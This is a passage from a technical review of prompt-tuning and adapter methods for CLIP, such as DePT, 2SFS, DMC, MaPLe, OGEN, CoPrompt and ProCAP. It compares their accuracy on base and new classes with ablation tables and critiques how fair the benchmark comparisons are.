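|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 81.50 | 69.77 | 75.18 |
| With a head trained on image features only | 81.11 | 70.93 | 75.68 |
| With a head trained on image and text features | 82.14 | 71.82 | 76.63 |
| With averaged predictions on base images as well (DePT) | 83.66 | 71.82 | 77.29 |

The second row suggests another possible explanation for much of DePT's gain on new classes, which is that the prompt is trained less. In this version the head receives only image features, and CoOp freezes the image encoder, so the head can't affect the prompt. If the loss weights stayed the same, the only change to the prompt's training was that its usual loss was weighted 0.3 instead of 1, which acts like a lower learning rate. New-class accuracy still rose by 1.16 points, more than half of DePT's total gain, while base accuracy fell slightly.

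That gain is also concentrated in three datasets. DePT raised CoOp's new-class accuracy by 8.97 points on EuroSAT, 6.43 on DTD and 5.23 on FGVCAircraft. The changes on the other eight datasets, including a 2.33-point drop on Flowers102, roughly cancelled out.

DePT must be told whether an image comes from the base or new classes, because its extra head has no output for new classes. If it averaged the predictions for every image, the new classes could share at most 30% of the probability, and one could win only when the extra head had very low confidence in every base class. With a joint label set, DePT would have to rely on the image-text comparison alone, which has an H of 76.63 when base and new classes are tested separately. Even the full version doesn't reach the 78.23 available from switching prompts. Adding DePT to methods that are already anchored gives better results, raising H from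 77.25 to 79.10 with KgCoOp and from 79.76 to 80.43 with PromptSRC. Both methods improved on base and new classes.

Farina and colleagues separate the goals more completely in 2SFS (Two-Stage Few-Shot Adaptation), which trains the shared and base-specific parameters one after the other. It follows from their finding that new-class accuracy rises before it falls:

1. For the first 2,880 of 4,800 updates, train only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers in both encoders, using the prompt "a photo of a [class]".
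2. Freeze both encoders and compute a text feature for each base class.
3. For the remaining 1,920 updates, adjust these base-class features as the weights of a linear classifier.
4. At test time, use the trained weights for base classes and the frozen text encoder for all other class names.

The second stage changes neither the image features nor the text features of new classes, so it can't lower new-class accuracy in the separate test. 2SFS averages 85.55% on base classes, 2.86 points above CoOp's 2022 result, and 75.48% on new classes, 1.26 points above CLIP. Its H is 80.20. It beats CLIP on the new classes of eight datasets and is within two points of it on the other three (StanfordCars, FGVCAircraft and Flowers102). Its weakest result relative to other methods is on EuroSAT, where the first stage probably runs too long and its H is 79.29, compared with MaPLe's 82.35.

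Farina and colleagues measured the benefit of the second stage with training images for all classes. The classifier added 11.2 points over the first stage alone on FGVCAircraft and 10.6 on StanfordCars, but lost 1.4 on Food101 and 0.4 on OxfordPets. The separation clearly helps on datasets where the classes look very similar. But 2SFS also adjusts the image features, which CoOp and DePT can't do when only text prompts are trainable, so its lead over them doesn't come from separation alone.

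2SFS doesn't need to know which half an image belongs to. It chooses a weight vector by class name, and a developer always knows which names had training images. Its prediction rule already covers a list containing both kinds of class:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{k}\, \cos(f, \phi_k)$$

where $f$ is the tuned image feature and $\phi_k$ is a trained weight vector if class k is a base class and a text feature otherwise. The results above come from separate label sets, however. The second stage trains base-class weights only against one another, so with a joint label set they might score too high on images of new classes, as in the older zero-shot classifiers that Chao and colleagues tested. Starting from text features and comparing only directions should limit this bias, but a joint test would be needed to measure it.

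### Different prompts for base and new classes

*DPC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), short for Dual-Prompt Collaboration, keeps two prompts instead of adding a classifier. It starts from a prompt P that CoOp or another method has already trained, freezes it, and trains a copy, P′, further on the base classes. To make this training harder, P ranks the base classes for each training image, and the method adds images from the highest-ranked wrong classes. P′ then learns to match all these images to their class names and the names to their images, much as CLIP did in pretraining.

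At test time, DPC mixes the prompt vectors themselves:

$$\tilde P_{\text{base}} = \omega_b P' + (1-\omega_b) P, \qquad \tilde P_{\text{new}} = \omega_n P' + (1-\omega_n) P$$

With $\omega_n = 0$, DPC uses the original prompt for new classes, so its further training on base classes doesn't affect new-class accuracy. Applied to CoOp, DPC raised base accuracy from 81.98% to 85.15% and left new-class accuracy at 68.84%, so H rose from 74.84 to 76.13. It did not recover any of the accuracy CoOp had already lost on new classes.

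DPC chooses its mixing weight based on whether it is classifying base or new classes. A developer with that information could use the hand-written prompt for the new classes instead of CoOp's. Combining DPC's base accuracy with CLIP's 74.22% on new classes would give an H of 79.31, over three points higher than DPC's own. DPC is therefore more convincing as a way to train a better base-class prompt than as a solution to the trade-off.

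When only the text prompts are trainable, DPC could also handle a label set that mixes base and new classes by choosing the prompt for each class name, as 2SFS chooses its weights. The two prompts' scores might not be comparable, though, because training never compares them. Mixed label sets are harder for methods such as MaPLe and PromptSRC, which also have prompts in the image encoder. The image feature then depends on which prompt the model uses, so the model would have to encode every image twice, once with each prompt, unless it was already clear whether the image showed a base or a new class.

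*CoCoA-Mix* combines a learned prompt with a hand-written one by mixing their scores. If $s_i(k)$ is the cosine similarity between the image and class k under prompt i, the mixture uses $\sum_i \pi_i s_i(k)$, where the weights $\pi_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1. For an image of class y,

$$-\log p_{\text{mix}}(y) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \pi_i s_i(y) + \log\sum_k \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \pi_i s_i(k)\Big) \le \sum_i \pi_i\big(-\log p_i(y)\big)$$

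The inequality holds because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. It means the mixture's cross-entropy is never higher than the weighted average of the prompts' cross-entropies. That average can't be lower than the best single prompt's, so with fixed weights the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement over using that prompt alone. The theorem is more useful when the weights differ between base and new classes, because the mixture can then give more weight to whichever prompt is better for each group.

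CoCoA-Mix learns one weight for base classes by minimising cross-entropy on the training images. To learn the other weight, it builds a set of outside classes from random words or strings, then adjusts the weight until the learned prompt is less confident than the hand-written one when choosing among these classes. This requires no names or images of the real new classes.

*CoCoA-Mix* reports an average improvement in H of 15.28% over zero-shot CLIP. This appears to be a relative gain, so it isn't comparable with the point differences reported for other methods. Because the weights depend on the class set, the method needs a record of which class names had training images. In the separate test, that also reveals which half of the classes the image came from. With a joint label set, the method could apply the base weight to scores for base names and the outside weight to the others, without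 information about where the image came from. *CoCoA-Mix* also tests class-incremental learning, where new classes arrive in stages and the model must choose among all classes seen so far. Average accuracy there was 5.6 points higher, which is encouraging for joint label sets, although every class in that task has labelled images by the time of testing.

DeCoOp, the 2024 method whose paper criticised H for hiding confusion between the halves, chooses between a tuned prompt and the hand-written one separately for each image. The choice depends on detectors that estimate whether the image shows a base class. These detectors train only on base classes, some of which stand in for new ones. DeCoOp therefore doesn't need to be told which half an image's class belongs to, and it was designed for label sets that contain both halves.

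The switching system's success depends on its detector. Suppose the detector sends 80% of base-class images and 80% of new-class images to the right prompt, and is no more likely to misroute difficult images than easy ones. Using the 2022 averages, the system would then score 80.02% on base classes and 72.02% on new ones, even with separate label sets. Its H would fall from 78.23 with perfect routing to 75.81, about the same as CoCoOp's. A joint label set would add errors from confusing base class names with new ones.

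### MERGETUNE and DMC: two prompts joined by a path

MERGETUNE trains a single prompt, but it adds a loss on the path between two classifiers. Starting from a finished CoOp prompt with text features $w_{\text{old}}$, it trains a prompt $c$ with text features $w(c)$ on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(w(c)) + \lambda R(w(c)) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big((1-\alpha)w_{\text{old}} + \alpha w(c)\big)\Big]$$

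after rescaling the mixed text features to length one. The last term is the average cross-entropy over classifiers between the old prompt and the new one. It favours solutions connected to the old prompt by a path along which the loss stays low, a property known as linear mode connectivity.

The method of Marouf and colleagues, Decoupled Mode Connectivity (DMC), puts a trainable prompt at each end of the path:

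1. Make two copies of a finished prompt, one for specialisation and one for generalisation.
2. Train the specialisation prompt with cross-entropy on the base classes. A weak additional penalty, the Visual Anchor, keeps its predictions near CLIP's.
3. Train the generalisation prompt to keep its text features close to those of the hand-written prompt.
4. At each update, mix the two sets of text features in a random proportion, and train both prompts to lower the mixture's cross-entropy.
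5. After training, mix the text features once, with a weight of 0.20 on specialisation, and use the result for every class.

DMC mixes text features rather than prompts because the text encoder is nonlinear, so linearly interpolating between two prompts doesn't linearly interpolate between their classifiers. The mixture needs no more computation per image than CoOp.

The path loss sends cross-entropy gradients to both prompts, so they are not fully independent. Training the generalisation prompt still involves a trade-off between fitting the base classes and staying near CLIP, and the lemma applies to that trade-off too. DMC weakens the conflict within each prompt but doesn't remove it.

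In practice the final classifier stays fairly close to CLIP. In the training runs that Marouf and colleagues plotted, the generalisation prompt's text features ended with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 to those of the hand-written prompts. When DMC started from CoOp, the average similarity between the two learned prompts' features was 0.628, an angle of about 51 degrees. A mixture that gives the other prompt a weight of 0.20 therefore lies about 10 degrees from the generalisation prompt's features.

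The table gives the average of the 11 per-dataset H values. The published results come from the original papers, and the other two columns are averages of three runs by Marouf and colleagues.

| Starting method | Published result | After MERGETUNE | After DMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 70.83 | 76.45 | 77.23 |
| KgCoOp | 76.71 | 76.43 | 76.76 |
| MMA | 79.72 | 72.58 | 73.16 |

Starting from CoOp, DMC beats MERGETUNE by 0.78 points on average and on nine of the 11 datasets. The clearest gain is on StanfordCars, from 73.38 to 75.21, where the spread between runs is below 0.4 for both methods. The gain on EuroSAT is larger, at 2.30 points, but the spread is almost four points. On ImageNet the difference is 0.01. With KgCoOp as the starting point, the average gain is 0.33 points, which leaves DMC level with KgCoOp's published result. KgCoOp is already anchored, so DMC probably has less to improve.

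Most of DMC's improvement over CoOp comes from continuing to train with an anchor rather than from the second prompt. On the four datasets where Marouf and colleagues re-ran CoOp, its average H was 79.52, compared with 81.48 for MERGETUNE and 81.95 for DMC. MERGETUNE gained 1.96 points over CoOp, and the second prompt and the Visual Anchor together added another 0.47. Without the anchor on the generalisation prompt, both prompts specialised in the base classes and H fell to 78.07, so a second prompt doesn't help by itself.

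Even the 0.47 points may depend on how well the single prompt is tuned. On Flowers102, DMC scored 84.33 in this comparison and MERGETUNE 82.86. In another experiment, the MERGETUNE loss with a slightly stronger anchor and a lower weight on the path averaged 84.24 over three runs, almost level with DMC. The procedure also differed slightly, because Marouf and colleagues tested DMC at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on base classes and MERGETUNE at the end of training.

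The curves are better evidence of a real improvement than the averages are. In all four main plots (Caltech101, SUN397, UCF101 and EuroSAT), some mixing weights give DMC higher accuracy on both base and new classes than MERGETUNE's single point. On DTD, however, DMC was slightly worse than MERGETUNE. A stronger test would compare DMC's curve with a curve for single prompts, made by training MERGETUNE with many anchor weights.

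Training the generalisation prompt seems worthwhile. When Marouf and colleagues replaced it with CLIP's fixed text features and retrained the other prompt, H at a mixing weight of 0.20 fell by 2.5 points on Flowers102, 1.8 on StanfordCars and 7.4 on EuroSAT. Extra capacity doesn't explain DMC's results, because a CoOp prompt with 16 context vectors, which has twice as many parameters as DMC, scored between 1.07 and 5.07 points lower on four datasets.

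Choosing the mixing weight without images of new classes is difficult. Validation accuracy on the base classes keeps rising as the specialisation prompt gets more weight, so choosing the weight this way gives a value near 1, which lowered H by 7.19 points on Flowers102 in one set of runs. Treating half of the base classes as stand-ins for new ones failed in the same way, because the prompts had been trained on both halves. Marouf and colleagues chose 0.20 using the new-class results on Flowers102 and Caltech101, then used it for every dataset. On eight of the other datasets, it was on average only 0.18 points below the best weight for each. Other pairs of datasets usually gave similar weights.

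MERGETUNE and DMC use the same classifier for every image, so neither requires knowing whether an image belongs to a base or a new class. Both would also work unchanged with a joint label set, since one prompt or one fixed mixture produces all the text features. The system that switches between CoOp's prompt and the hand-written one has an H of 77.93 by the averaging method in the table, 0.70 points above DMC, but it does require knowing whether each image's class is base or new.

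### An idealised bound

Marouf and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring anchors that treat all classes alike. They call a penalty class-permutation invariant if reordering the classes, in both the tuned and the original text features, leaves its value unchanged. The average cosine distance to CLIP's features has this property, but a penalty that gives some classes more weight than others because of their training data does not. Their result is that replacing an invariant penalty with one that isn't invariant lowers new-class accuracy by at least

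$$\frac{I(c;\,Y_{\text{base}})}{\log |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{new}}|}$$

where $I(c; Y_{\text{base}})$ is the information the prompt carries about the base labels and $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{new}}|$ is the number of new classes. The proof treats the prompt as a store of fixed capacity, so information about base labels takes up room that information about new labels could have used. Fano's inequality, which limits accuracy by the information available, turns the lost room into lost accuracy.

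This bound is idealised and doesn't predict the loss in a real model. It assumes that the prompt trained with the invariant penalty uses its whole capacity for the new classes and carries no information about the base labels. No prompt trained with cross-entropy on those labels would meet that condition. It also assumes that learning to recognise base classes doesn't help with new ones, but the early rise in new-class accuracy found by Farina and colleagues suggests that the two can improve together. Marouf and colleagues trained with only one non-invariant penalty, the anchor weighted by Fisher information, and it slightly raised H on both datasets. They present the bound as motivation for their choice of penalties and don't rely on its size.

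### The failure on MMA

DMC does badly with MMA (Multi-Modal Adapter), which trains small added modules (adapters) in both encoders instead of prompts. The combination's H is 6.56 points below MMA's published H, and lower on every dataset. On EuroSAT, the combination's H is 60.57, compared with 83.87 for MMA alone and 60.03 for zero-shot CLIP.

Marouf and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the two sets of adapters producing almost the same text features. Their average cosine similarity is 0.996, so every mixture gives nearly the same classifier and DMC gains nothing useful by choosing between them. Making the generalisation adapters ten times stronger lowered the similarity on Flowers102 to 0.951 and raised H from 76.37 to 79.18. Making them 100 times stronger lowered the similarity to 0.780, but the adapters then overfitted the base classes and H fell to 73.78. Both scores are well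 below MMA's published 85.48.

The lack of separation explains why the second set of adapters adds so little, but not why the results are so far below MMA's. MERGETUNE has only one set and scores slightly lower still. Removing the anchor from DMC raised H on EuroSAT by only about three points, so excessive anchoring isn't the main cause either. The comparison uses MMA's published scores, and the checkpoint that Marouf and colleagues continued training may already have scored below them. Testing that checkpoint in their own code before further training would show how much accuracy MERGETUNE and DMC lost.

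## Tuning both encoders and adding outside knowledge

MMA is one of the methods that adapt CLIP's image encoder as well as its text encoder. To classify an image of new class C correctly, the model must score C higher than each rival D, so $f\cdot(w_C - w_D)$ must be positive. Text prompts can change only the text features $w_C$ and $w_D$, not the image features $f$. If CLIP gives photographs of two classes nearly the same image features, no choice of text features will separate them reliably.

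Tuning the image encoder also changes f, which could help with every class in a dataset. But the tuned encoder also processes photographs of new classes, so a change that suits only the base classes can now reduce accuracy on new classes through the image encoder as well as the text encoder.

### MaPLe: image prompts computed from text prompts

Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022), in *MaPLe*, put prompts in both encoders and linked them:

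1. In each of the first nine of the text encoder's 12 layers, insert two trainable vectors of 512 numbers.
2. Multiply each vector by a trainable matrix, with a different matrix for each layer, to get a vector of the 768 numbers that the image encoder uses.
3. Insert the results into the same layer of the image encoder.
4. Train the text vectors and the matrices with cross-entropy on the base classes for five epochs.

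MaPLe averages 82.28% on base classes and 75.14% on new ones, for an H of 78.55. It was among the first prompt-tuning methods to beat zero-shot CLIP's average on new classes without giving up most of the gain on base classes. The ablations show how much of this comes from the image side:

| Version | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 2022 result | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoOp with CoCoOp's training settings | 80.85 | 70.02 | 75.04 |
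| Prompts in several layers, image encoder only | 80.24 | 73.43 | 76.68 |
| Prompts in several layers, text encoder only | 81.72 | 73.81 | 77.56 |
| Both encoders, independent prompts | 82.15 | 74.07 | 77.90 |
| Both encoders, linked prompts (MaPLe) | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |

MaPLe scores 11.92 points higher on new classes than the 2022 CoOp. Different training settings for CoOp account for 6.80 of those points, and using text prompts in several layers adds 3.79. Adding image prompts contributes only 0.26, and linking them to the text prompts 1.07. Image prompts alone leave new-class accuracy below CLIP's 74.22%, so adapting only the image encoder doesn't remove the trade-off.

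Khattak and colleagues attribute the benefit of linking to better cooperation between the two encoders. But after training, the image prompts are fixed numbers that depend on neither the image nor the class names. A developer could store them, delete the matrices, and be left with two independent sets of prompts. Linking must therefore help by changing training, much as CoCoOp's Meta-Net did when its input was a constant random vector. The matrices hold nearly all of MaPLe's 3.55 million parameters. When all layers shared one matrix, H was 78.11, only 0.21 above independent prompts.

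Training details can affect new-class accuracy more than linking the two encoders' prompts does. PromptSRC's unanchored starting model and the independent version in MaPLe's ablation both use independent prompts in both encoders, but PromptSRC's model is 2.28 points less accurate on new classes. That gap is about twice the gain from linking.

MaPLe beats CLIP on new classes in seven of the 11 datasets, but its average lead also depends heavily on EuroSAT, where its accuracy is 9.18 points higher. Without EuroSAT, the average lead falls from 0.92 points to 0.10.

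### MMA: adapters in the upper layers

Each adapter in MMA compresses a layer's vector from d numbers to a much smaller number r, applies a nonlinear function σ and expands the result back to d numbers:

$$A(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{down}} + b_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}} + b_{\text{up}}$$

MMA adds adapters to a few of the higher layers in both encoders. The two encoders' adapters share some weights, so image and text features both influence their training. MMA averages 83.20% on base classes and 76.80% on new ones, for an H of 79.87. *RMAdapter* (2025) copies MMA's adapter placement and also trains its adapters to reconstruct their input.

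MMA scores 82.34% on EuroSAT's new classes, compared with 64.05% for CLIP and 73.23% for MaPLe. EuroSAT again accounts for much of the average improvement on new classes, making up about three fifths of MMA's lead over CLIP and half of its lead over MaPLe.

On EuroSAT's base classes, however, MMA scores 85.46%, 8.61 points below MaPLe. It may train too little on this dataset to fit the base classes closely. According to *MMLoP*, MMA is one of several methods that train for only five to eight epochs to avoid overfitting, and a EuroSAT epoch has 80 images. In a separate test where MMA trained on all ten EuroSAT classes, its accuracy was 85.0% with 16 images per class but 42.4% with four, below zero-shot CLIP's 47.5%.

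### MMLoP: the same design with far fewer parameters

MMLoP tunes both encoders with 11,500 trainable parameters, about 1/300 as many as MaPLe. It inserts four prompt vectors into each of the first nine layers of both encoders. Within a layer, each encoder's four vectors are multiples of a single trained vector. The encoders have separate trained vectors but share the four multipliers.

| Version | Base | New | H |
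|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts in both encoders | 84.21 | 71.79 | 77.51 |
| With each layer's prompts as multiples of one vector | 83.70 | 71.39 | 77.06 |
| With anchored features and predictions | 83.60 | 74.48 | 78.78 |
| With the average shift in text features removed | 83.78 | 75.12 | 79.20 |
| With multipliers shared by the encoders (MMLoP) | 83.79 | 75.98 | 79.70 |

Using fewer parameters didn't improve new-class accuracy. Anchoring, which follows PromptSRC closely, provided 3.09 of the 4.19 points gained. Sharing the multipliers added 0.86, similar to the effect of MaPLe's link.

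The fourth row's correction subtracts the average change that tuning makes to the text features. A shift shared by all classes has little effect on their ranking, so the correction may help mainly because the anchor then penalises only the changes that differ between classes.

### SHIP and OGEN: artificial images of missing classes

The methods so far learn only from labelled images of base classes. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Generalization for CLIP with Synthesized Prompts*, also use the names of the new classes. Their method, SHIP, generates artificial image features for those names and trains on them:

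1. A small encoder compresses the image feature of a base-class photograph into a code z.
2. A second network turns z into a shift and adds it to four trainable prompt vectors.
3. CLIP's frozen text encoder processes these vectors with the class name. Training makes its output match the original image feature, while keeping the codes close to a standard normal distribution.
4. For a new class, SHIP draws a random z and puts the new name through steps 2 and 3.
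5. CoOp, or another tuning method, then trains on real features from the base classes and artificial ones from the new classes.

With SHIP, CoOp's new-class accuracy rose from 63.22% to 73.69%, still 0.53 points below CLIP's, and its base accuracy fell from 82.69% to 80.03%. The gain in new-class accuracy depended on the quality of the artificial features. When Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a generator trained from scratch, new-class accuracy reached only 69.32%.

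SHIP's artificial image features are outputs of the text encoder, so training CoOp on them resembles anchoring. This training pulls the learned text feature for each new class name towards the feature CLIP produces for that name with another prompt. KgCoOp reaches about the same new-class accuracy, 73.60%, by anchoring only the base classes.

SHIP performs best when combined with Tip-Adapter, which stores labelled image features and compares test images with them. Tip-Adapter can't recognise classes for which it has no stored features, so SHIP supplies artificial ones. Together they score 83.80% on base classes and 76.42% on new ones, for an H of 79.94.

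SHIP also reduced CoOp's loss when the model had to choose among all classes at once. In this test, CoOp trained on every available image of the seen classes. The table gives accuracy on the unseen classes:

| Dataset | CLIP | CoOp | CoOp with SHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 55.2 | 49.2 | 55.3 |
| AWA2 (animals) | 88.3 | 72.7 | 84.1 |
| Oxford Flowers | 65.6 | 52.2 | 69.0 |

OGEN, from Zang and colleagues, also produces artificial image features, but builds them from real images of similar base classes. For "raccoon", it finds the three base classes with the closest text features, which might include "cat" and "bear". It takes one random image feature from each, and an attention layer combines them into a feature for a raccoon. OGEN then trains the prompt to classify real and artificial features among all the classes together. It also keeps the model's current predictions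 close to those from an average of recent versions of the generator.

It is unclear whether OGEN trains on the names of the actual new classes. Zang and colleagues describe dividing the training set's classes into "known" and "unknown" ones, which would make the unknown classes stand-ins for the new ones, but elsewhere they use "unknown" and "new" interchangeably.

| Method | Training epochs | Base, without → with OGEN | New, without → with OGEN |
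|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 200 | 82.69 → 83.47 | 63.22 → 69.54 |
| CoOp with SHIP | 200 | 80.03 → 80.79 | 73.69 → 76.14 |
| KgCoOp | 100 | 80.73 → 81.34 | 73.60 → 75.68 |
| CoCoOp | 10 | 80.47 → 79.86 | 71.69 → 73.35 |
| MaPLe | 5 | 82.28 → 82.40 | 75.14 → 76.37 |
| PromptSRC | 20 | 84.26 → 84.17 | 76.10 → 76.86 |

OGEN helps most with long training, where there is more overfitting to correct. Training CoOp for less time gives about the same new-class accuracy as OGEN (70.02% in the MaPLe paper's run), but a base accuracy of 80.85% instead of OGEN's 83.47%. OGEN's advantage over a well-chosen training length is therefore about 2.6 points on the base classes.

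The ablations only partly support the idea of borrowing from similar classes. Building each artificial feature from three random base classes gave 68.30% accuracy on new classes, compared with 69.02% for the three most similar ones. That difference is smaller than the spread of ±1.25 between runs. Generating features from the class name without any base images gave 64.08%. Real photographs from the web worked better than artificial features only when there were several times as many of them.

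### CoPrompt: descriptions written by a language model

*Consistency-Guided Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Roy and Etemad, 2024) introduces CoPrompt, which extends MaPLe's prompts to all 12 layers and adds adapters after both encoders. To anchor the tuned encoders to frozen CLIP, the loss penalises the angle between their features on slightly different inputs. For example, the tuned text encoder gets "a photo of a dog", while the frozen one gets a sentence about dogs written by the language model GPT-3. The tuned and frozen image encoders get different random crops or mirror images of the same photograph. The GPT-3 descriptions cover only base classes, so training doesn't need the new class names.

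CoPrompt averages 84.00% on base classes and 77.23% on new ones, for an H of 80.48.

| Version | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |
| With adapters only | 83.10 | 74.31 | 78.45 |
| With the anchor only, same inputs | 82.90 | 76.36 | 79.50 |
| With the anchor and varied inputs | 83.40 | 76.90 | 80.02 |
| With adapters as well (CoPrompt) | 84.00 | 77.23 | 80.48 |

The outside knowledge contributes little. Replacing GPT-3's sentences with the plain template lowered H by 0.39 points, and the much weaker GPT-2 did almost as well as GPT-3 (80.46). More than half of the new-class gain over MaPLe comes from anchoring with identical inputs. Adapters lowered new-class accuracy without the anchor but raised it with the anchor, so anchoring seems to make the extra parameters safer to train.

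CoPrompt's lead over earlier methods also depends on choosing the anchor's weight separately for each dataset. On EuroSAT, a weight of 0.1 gives an H of 85.84, while a weight of 8, which works best on most datasets, gives 78.63. The published results use the better weight for almost every dataset. With these choices, the mean of the 11 datasets' H values is 80.30, compared with 79.65 for the best single weight and 79.77 for PromptSRC, which uses the same weights on every dataset.

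### PromptKD: a larger model and unlabelled images

PromptKD adds a larger, stronger CLIP model as a teacher and more images from the dataset, without labels. A smaller CLIP model, the student, learns prompts by imitating the teacher's predictions on these images. Because the images need no labels, they can include photographs of the new classes. The teacher can also score them against the new class names, so the student trains directly on the task it is tested on.

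The standard comparison with zero-shot CLIP is therefore too easy for PromptKD. A larger CLIP is usually more accurate before any tuning, so a student that copies it may beat the small CLIP on new classes even if tuning on the base classes lowered the teacher's new-class accuracy. A fairer test would measure the teacher's new-class accuracy before and after tuning, and compare students trained from each version.

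### Comparing methods with different inputs

The table groups results by what training uses besides the labelled base images. The figures for SkipT and MPCLe, two recent tuning methods, come from *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026). SAR is Jung and Lee's method for preserving similarities between classes.

| Extra input | Method | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ProCAP (2026) | 85.43 | 77.61 | 81.33 |
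| None | SkipT (2025) | 85.04 | 77.53 | 81.11 |
| None | MPCLe (2026) | 84.91 | 76.61 | 80.55 |
| None | MMLoP (2026) | 83.79 | 75.98 | 79.70 |
| Generated descriptions of base classes | CoPrompt (2024) | 84.00 | 77.23 | 80.48 |
| Generated names of related classes | SAR with CoOp (2025) | 82.79 | 73.75 | 78.01 |
| Names of the new classes | SHIP with Tip-Adapter (2023) | 83.80 | 76.42 | 79.94 |
| Names of new or stand-in classes | OGEN with PromptSRC (2024) | 84.17 | 76.86 | 80.34 |

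A single ranking by H would compare methods that need different information and resources. The scores for SHIP and the Novel Feature Learner apply only when the names of the new classes are known during training, and adding a class later would mean generating more features and tuning again. PromptKD suits someone with a large collection of unlabelled photographs and access to a bigger model.

The two best results in the table use no extra information, so adding it doesn't guarantee a higher score. But the methods also differ in what they tune. SAR tunes only text prompts, while ProCAP tunes prompts in both encoders, so SAR's lower H doesn't mean that generated names are useless. The effect of an extra input is clearer when the rest of the method stays the same, as in CoPrompt's comparison of GPT-3 sentences with the plain template.

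Even results in the same group may not be directly comparable. *MMLoP* reports an H of 79.70 for its own method and 79.62 for PromptSRC, but PromptSRC's paper reports 79.97, which would put PromptSRC ahead. Most of the difference between the two PromptSRC figures comes from EuroSAT, where its accuracy on new classes is 68.33% in *MMLoP* and 73.90% in PromptSRC's paper.

### ProCAP and the state of results in 2026

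ProCAP has the highest H in the table. Like MaPLe, it puts prompts in nine layers of both encoders, but it uses attention at each layer to pass information both ways between the image and text prompts. ProCAP also adds random noise to the prompts during training and uses a second matching loss between images and class names.

ProCAP's attention, noise and matching loss may not explain most of its improvement. On four datasets, Abbas and colleagues report an average of 84.86 for ProCAP and 79.46 for a MaPLe-style model, a gain of 5.40 points. Removing the attention lowers ProCAP's average by 0.65 points, removing the noise and its penalties lowers it by 0.94, and removing the matching loss lowers it by 0.81. Together, these drops add up to less than half of the gain. The parts may partly substitute for one another, but ProCAP also trains for 50 epochs, uses extra image augmentations on some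 datasets and starts from dataset-specific wording such as "a centered satellite photo of a".

Recent methods beat zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of most datasets, though often by small margins. The table uses each method's results on the individual datasets.

| Method | Average lead over CLIP on new classes | Lead without EuroSAT | Datasets where it beats CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp with SHIP | −0.53 | −0.87 | 4 |
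| MaPLe | +0.92 | +0.10 | 7 |
| 2SFS | +1.26 | +1.08 | 8 |
| MMLoP | +1.76 | +0.43 | 6 |
| PromptSRC | +1.88 | +1.08 | 10 |
| PromptSRC with OGEN | +2.63 | +1.63 | 10 |
| MMA | +2.72 | +1.16 | 8 |
| CoPrompt | +3.02 | +1.87 | 9 |
| ProCAP | +3.39 | +1.66 | 10 |

(MMA's lead is 2.58 if calculated from its published average, which is slightly lower than the average of its individual results.)

On new classes, ProCAP beats CLIP on every dataset except Flowers102, where it is 2.20 points behind. But more than half of its average lead comes from EuroSAT, where it is 20.69 points ahead. Without EuroSAT, CoPrompt is slightly ahead of ProCAP, and the leading methods beat CLIP by less than two points, far less than the 16 points ProCAP adds on base classes.

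Seed variation is too small to explain the improvement over CLIP, but large enough to make the ranking of the best methods uncertain. Over three runs, ProCAP's average accuracy varied by ±0.18 points on base classes and ±0.31 on new ones, with the largest variation on datasets such as DTD, EuroSAT and FGVCAircraft. If another method varied as much, a difference of less than about half a point on new classes could easily be due to chance. On new classes, ProCAP leads SkipT by 0.08 points and CoPrompt by 0.38. It trails HI²MA by 0.35 points; HI²MA, an adapter method from 2026, has a new-class accuracy of 77.96% and an H of 80.98.

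Repeating a run with other seeds also doesn't measure the effect of differences in setup. The two published versions of PromptSRC differ by 5.57 points on EuroSAT's new classes, which moves the 11-dataset average by half a point. Choosing CoPrompt's anchor weight for each dataset raises its average H by 0.65 points. Both effects are larger than ProCAP's 0.22-point lead over SkipT in H.
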